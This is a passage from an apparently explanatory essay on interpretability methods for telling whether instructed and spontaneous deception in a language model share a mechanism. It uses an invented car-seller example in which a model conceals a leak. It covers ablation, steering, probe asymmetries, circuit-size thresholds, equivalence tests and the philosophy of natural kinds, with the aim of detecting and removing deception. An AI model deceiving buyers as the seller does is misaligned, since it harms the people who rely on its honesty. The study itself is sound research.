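| Spontaneous contained in instructed | Near 1 from instructed to spontaneous, lower in reverse | Near 1 from instructed to spontaneous, lower in reverse | Works both ways | Spontaneous list falls inside the instructed list |
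| Redundant routes in different proportions | Intermediate both ways, higher if both routes are swapped | Removing both routes does more than the sum of the separate effects | Works both ways | Same features, active to different degrees |
| General-purpose parts only | Near 0 both ways | Near 0 once the control removes parts found in an honest task | May start the other seller's lies but shouldn't reliably stop them | Common features fire just as much in honest answers |

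The steering column barely varies, so successful steering in both directions rules out very little.

### A worked case

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an investigator runs four tests in both directions and gets the scores below, each with a 95% interval of about ±0.12. The control for the ablations removes parts of the model found in an honest task.

| Test | Instructed to spontaneous | Spontaneous to instructed |
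|---|---|---|
| Swapping the decision, best layer | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Ablating parts | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Ablating features | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Steering | 1.10 | 0.95 |

Removing the spontaneous seller's own parts lowers its concealment by 30 percentage points more than the control does, and removing the instructed parts lowers it by 18, so its ablation score is 18/30. For the instructed seller, removing its own parts lowers concealment by 65 points and removing the spontaneous parts lowers it by 30, so its score is 30/65.

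General-purpose parts can't explain these scores, because the control removes those parts. If the two kinds of deception used separate decisions, swap scores would be near 0 before the answer forms. If they shared one decision, scores would be near 1 in both directions at some layer, but the investigator has searched every layer and found none like this. If one decision contained the other, the score would be near 1 in one direction, but even the highest swap score has an interval that ends at 0.74.

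The two remaining explanations are that both kinds of deception share a core and each adds other parts, or that both use the same redundant routes in different proportions. The lists of parts don't show which is right. Suppose 12 parts appear on both lists, 18 only on the instructed list and 8 only on the spontaneous one. The 12 could be a core, or they could belong to two routes and have happened to clear the cutoff in both conditions.

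Hu and colleagues describe a mouse experiment with the same problem. Before a planned movement, a region in each half of the brain maintains a pattern of activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period, so each side could restore the other.

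The investigator can run a similar test on the spontaneous seller by removing the parts found only in spontaneous lies, then the parts found only in instructed lies, and then both groups together. The percentages are concealment rates, adjusted for the control.

| Removed from the spontaneous seller | Prediction with a shared core | Prediction with redundant routes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 40% |
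| Parts found only in spontaneous lies | 28% | 28% |
| Parts found only in instructed lies | 40% | 36% |
| Both groups | 28% | 12% |

If there is a shared core, the spontaneous seller doesn't use the instructed-only parts, so removing them makes no difference even after the spontaneous-only parts are gone. If the routes are redundant, the instructed-only parts compensate when the spontaneous-only parts are removed, so removing both groups lowers concealment by 28 points, more than the 16-point sum of their separate effects. A result near 20% would suggest both a core and some redundancy. The investigator should also run the experiment on the instructed seller, whose backup parts may differ.

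### Unequal scores without containment

In the worked case, transfer to the spontaneous seller is better in every test. Unequal scores can also arise when the two mechanisms are identical, so this difference would not show that instructed deception contains spontaneous deception, even if the first column were close to 1.

Classifiers can transfer better in one direction than the other simply because one dataset is noisier. Some neuroscientists who trained classifiers on brain scans from one task and tested them on another took this asymmetry as evidence that one task used a subset of the other's neurons. *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification* (van den Hurk and Op de Beeck, 2019) simulated two sets of scans with the same underlying pattern but different amounts of noise. Classifiers trained on the noisy set and tested on the clean set did better than those trained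 on the clean set and tested on the noisy one. The gap was more than 10 percentage points when the signal-to-noise ratio was about 0.05 in one set and above 0.4 in the other.

They also simulated true subsets. Classifiers trained on the set with fewer informative points did better on the larger set than classifiers trained on the larger set did on the smaller one. When the subset was small enough, this happened even with equal noise. They conclude that an asymmetry can support a claim about subsets only if the two sets are about equally noisy.

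If spontaneous deception is contained in instructed deception, probes should transfer better from spontaneous to instructed lies, and ablations better from instructed to spontaneous. A probe trained on spontaneous lies has to rely on c, which is present in both conditions, while a probe trained on instructed lies may rely on a, which spontaneous lies lack. Luikham found opposite asymmetries of this kind for probes and steering, but attributes them to differences in signal strength and label noise, which could produce the same pattern.

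Label noise shrinks the measured difference between honest and deceptive responses. Suppose both conditions use the same direction, but 20% of the spontaneous responses are mislabeled, in the honest and deceptive groups alike. The average of the responses labeled deceptive is then 0.8 times the true deceptive average plus 0.2 times the true honest average, and the reverse holds for those labeled honest. The difference between the groups shrinks to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of its true length. If the investigator steers with the unscaled differences, the spontaneous vector is 0.6 times as strong as the instructed one, and the transfer scores are 0.6 one way and 1/0.6, or about 1.67, the other way.

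Differences in circuit size can also make one shared mechanism look like two, with one contained in the other. Suppose the same 30 heads produce both kinds of lie and contribute equally, but there are so few spontaneous lies that only 10 of the heads clear the cutoff for them. The spontaneous list then falls entirely inside the instructed one. Removing those 10 heads stops a third of the instructed lies, while removing all 30 stops all of the spontaneous ones.

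Multiplying the two scores, as with Luikham's steering results, gives a partial check. The product is 1 in both of these examples (0.6 × 1.67 and 1/3 × 3), but with true containment it is 1 × c/(c + a), which is less than 1. The check is only partial because a shared core with additions also gives a product below 1.

A better check is to weaken the stronger condition until the interventions work about equally well in their own conditions. The investigator can use a milder order, discard some instructed examples and deliberately flip the labels on others, while keeping the numbers of parts equal. If the asymmetry remains, containment becomes a more likely explanation.

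### Two heads or three

Even precise measurements need a cutoff to give a yes or no answer. A transfer score of 0.62 counts as a shared mechanism with a cutoff of 0.5 but not 0.7. The measured size of a circuit also depends on a cutoff for when a set of parts is good enough to count as the circuit.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on that cutoff. It defines a circuit's size as the smallest number of components that carry the answer in more than a chosen share of swaps (the threshold). In 30 small recurrent networks, all perfectly accurate on the same task, a 90% threshold gave a circuit size of two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

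They then studied GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture on the task with Matthew and Robert. All six were at least 98.9% accurate. At 90%, GPT-2 small needed three attention heads and each of the others needed two. At 95%, some of the five needed two heads and others needed three, although the five differed only in the random seed used for training. In one of them, the number rose from two to three and then returned to two during the second half of training.

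A difference of one head between the instructed seller's circuit and the spontaneous seller's may mean very little. With a 90% success threshold, for example, a circuit might need two heads in one condition and three in the other only because the best pair carries the lie 90.4% of the time in the first and 89.7% in the second. Reporting both success rates, or the circuit sizes over a range of thresholds, would show how close the two conditions are.

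He and colleagues also calculated how many interventions it takes to certify a claim about a circuit, which means asserting it with a limited risk of error (usually 5%). The number grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true success rate and the threshold:

number of interventions ∝ 1 / (success rate − threshold)²

If the threshold is 90%, certifying a set that succeeds 90.5% of the time takes about 16 times as many interventions as certifying one that succeeds 92% of the time. Researchers who only compare the success rate on a batch of prompts with the threshold will often be wrong when the true rate is this close to it. When the true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this shortcut led to false acceptance 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

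The number of interventions needed also depends on the form of the claim. A researcher can show that some set of two heads is enough by finding one pair that works, but showing that no set of two is enough requires ruling out every pair. In He and colleagues' tests on seven larger language models, showing that some pair was enough took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions, while ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000.

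For the two sellers, one example is enough to show that some small set of heads carries both kinds of lie, but showing that no small set does requires an exhaustive search. A researcher with a limited budget can therefore more easily confirm that the sellers share something than that they share nothing, and a failed search should count for less than a successful one.

### Why "no significant difference" isn't sameness

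Suppose an investigator removes the spontaneous seller's own parts in 50 simulated sales and the instructed seller's parts in another 50. The seller conceals the leak in 5 sales in the first group (10%) and 11 in the second (22%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference, −2 to 26 percentage points, includes 0, so the difference isn't statistically significant, and the investigator might report that the two removals work equally well.

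These rates produce the transfer score of 0.60 in the worked case, but the test found no difference because 50 sales are too few to detect one. Failing to find a difference is not evidence that two mechanisms are the same, since a very small experiment can fail to find one even when the mechanisms differ.

An equivalence test assumes that the two removals have meaningfully different effects unless there is evidence that the effects are similar. Before collecting data, the investigator chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The removals count as equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference between their effects falls inside the margin. Drug regulators use this approach for generic medicines, usually requiring the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of a generic's absorption to the original's to fall between 80% and 125%.

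The table uses a margin of 5 points either way and treats the sales as independent.

| Sales per group | Own parts removed | Other seller's parts removed | 95% interval for the difference | Significant difference? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 22% | −2 to 26 | No | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 10% | 22% | 8.8 to 15.2 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 10% | 11% | −1.7 to 3.7 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10% | 12% | 1.1 to 2.9 | Yes | Yes |

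Neither the first row nor the third shows a significant difference, but only the third is evidence of sameness. The difference in the last row is real but too small to matter.

A narrow margin requires more data, for the reason He and colleagues give. If the true difference is 1 point, it lies 4 points inside a margin of 5 but only 1 point inside a margin of 2, so the narrower margin needs roughly 16 times as much data. Statistics can't determine the margin, because whether a 5-point difference matters depends on what someone intends to do with the answer.

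### Lumping and splitting

Philosophers have argued about whether that dependence goes deeper. Their debate concerns natural kinds, such as gold or a disease, which are supposed to exist in nature and not just in our classifications. On one influential theory, the members of a kind share a cluster of properties because a common mechanism keeps them together. On this view, doctors should split a disorder that turns out to have two mechanisms and merge two disorders that have the same one.

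In *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), Craver objects that this only moves the problem, because people also have to decide when two mechanisms are of the same type. Craver thinks convention plays a partial but unavoidable role in that decision. In *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* (2021), Onishi and Serpico divide the argument into three problems, each with a counterpart in the car sale.

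Whether partial overlap counts as one mechanism or two depends on three choices. The first is how abstractly to describe a mechanism. "A signal reverses the answer" may fit both instructed and spontaneous deception, while a list of attention heads and directions fits only one of them. The second is where a mechanism begins. If it includes the step that reads the instruction to lie, the two kinds of deception have different mechanisms, but if it starts at a decision they share, they have the same one. The third is whether to group cases by their cause or by what the cause leads to. People catch HIV in several ways that lead to the same infection, so someone working on prevention may want several categories where someone working on treatment wants one. The same choice arises when separate triggers lead to a common decision to deceive.

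Craver argues that calling an effect too small to count is a judgment about our interests. Choosing an equivalence margin requires such a judgment. Counting only the differences that affect what a mechanism does would not avoid it because, according to Craver, any detectable difference has some effect.

The opposing view is that causal structure determines whether there is one mechanism or two. Khalidi defends a version of this view in which kinds are "nodes in causal networks", points from which many effects flow. Suppose the same internal state leads the seller to deny the leak, leave it out of the description and change the subject, whether the seller was ordered to deceive or was motivated by a commission. That state exists and has those effects whatever anyone wants to use it for. A researcher who called it two mechanisms would be mistaken, and would wrongly expect an intervention on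 one to leave the other unchanged.

Onishi and Serpico doubt that this removes human interests, because someone still has to decide how to draw the network. Gold's properties depend on its temperature as well as its atomic number, and the causal facts don't determine whether "gold at this temperature" is one node or two. They still think that once people have chosen a purpose, the world determines which grouping serves it.

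That seems right for the two sellers. Whether removing a certain direction stops both kinds of lie is a matter of fact, but whether to call the result "one mechanism" is partly a choice of words. The two sides would disagree much less about the table of structures than about how to label each row.

In *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, Craver (2004) argues that separate mechanisms justify splitting a kind only if they also differ in their surroundings or history, for instance in what triggers them. The amnesic patient H.M. could learn new skills but not new facts, which supports dividing memory into two kinds. But a person's kidneys can also fail independently, and nobody concludes that there are two kinds of blood filtering.

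Two interchangeable copies of a "conceal" circuit would do the same job, as two kidneys do, so they could reasonably count as one mechanism. The case for counting them as two would be stronger if one copy responded only to instructions and the other only to incentives.

Two mechanisms can also be similar in some ways and different in others. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways circuits in different models can correspond: they can do the same job, sit in similar places, appear at similar points in training, connect to other parts in similar ways, or occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations. For example, across copies of small Pythia models trained from different seeds, heads that attend to the previous word appeared at very similar points in training, but their positions varied more. For deception,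 we can compare timing without intervening on the model, by checking whether instructed and spontaneous lying emerge together in versions saved during training. If one emerges much later than the other, at least part of its mechanism probably formed separately.

### Detecting deception and removing it

Detecting deception requires a signal that accompanies both instructed and spontaneous lies, whether or not it causes them. If the two kinds of lie come from separate decisions but share an output stage, a probe on that stage could catch both, and it would be reasonable to treat them as one. Someone who wants to remove the decisions would have to find and remove each one, and so should treat them as two.

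Detection and removal also call for different groupings when the routes are redundant. Both routes are active in both sellers, so a sensitive enough probe on either one could detect the deception, but removal has to cover both.

Even for a single behavior, a direction that works well for detection can work poorly for steering. In the study by Galeone and colleagues, directions that detected invented things perfectly were poor at making the model refuse questions about them. Turning a detection direction 15 degrees toward the refusal direction raised refusals from 13% to 60% on the harder questions, while the model still refused few questions about real things.

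Some instructed deception is worth keeping, such as bluffing in a card game at the player's request. A developer who wants to keep it while stopping spontaneous lies needs to target the parts of the mechanism that only spontaneous lies use. A shared core helps a detector, but it makes the two kinds of deception harder to separate. If the worked case had such a core, removing the spontaneous-only parts would leave instructed lies intact but lower spontaneous concealment only from 40% to 28%. Lowering it further would require removing the core, which would also remove some of the bluffing.
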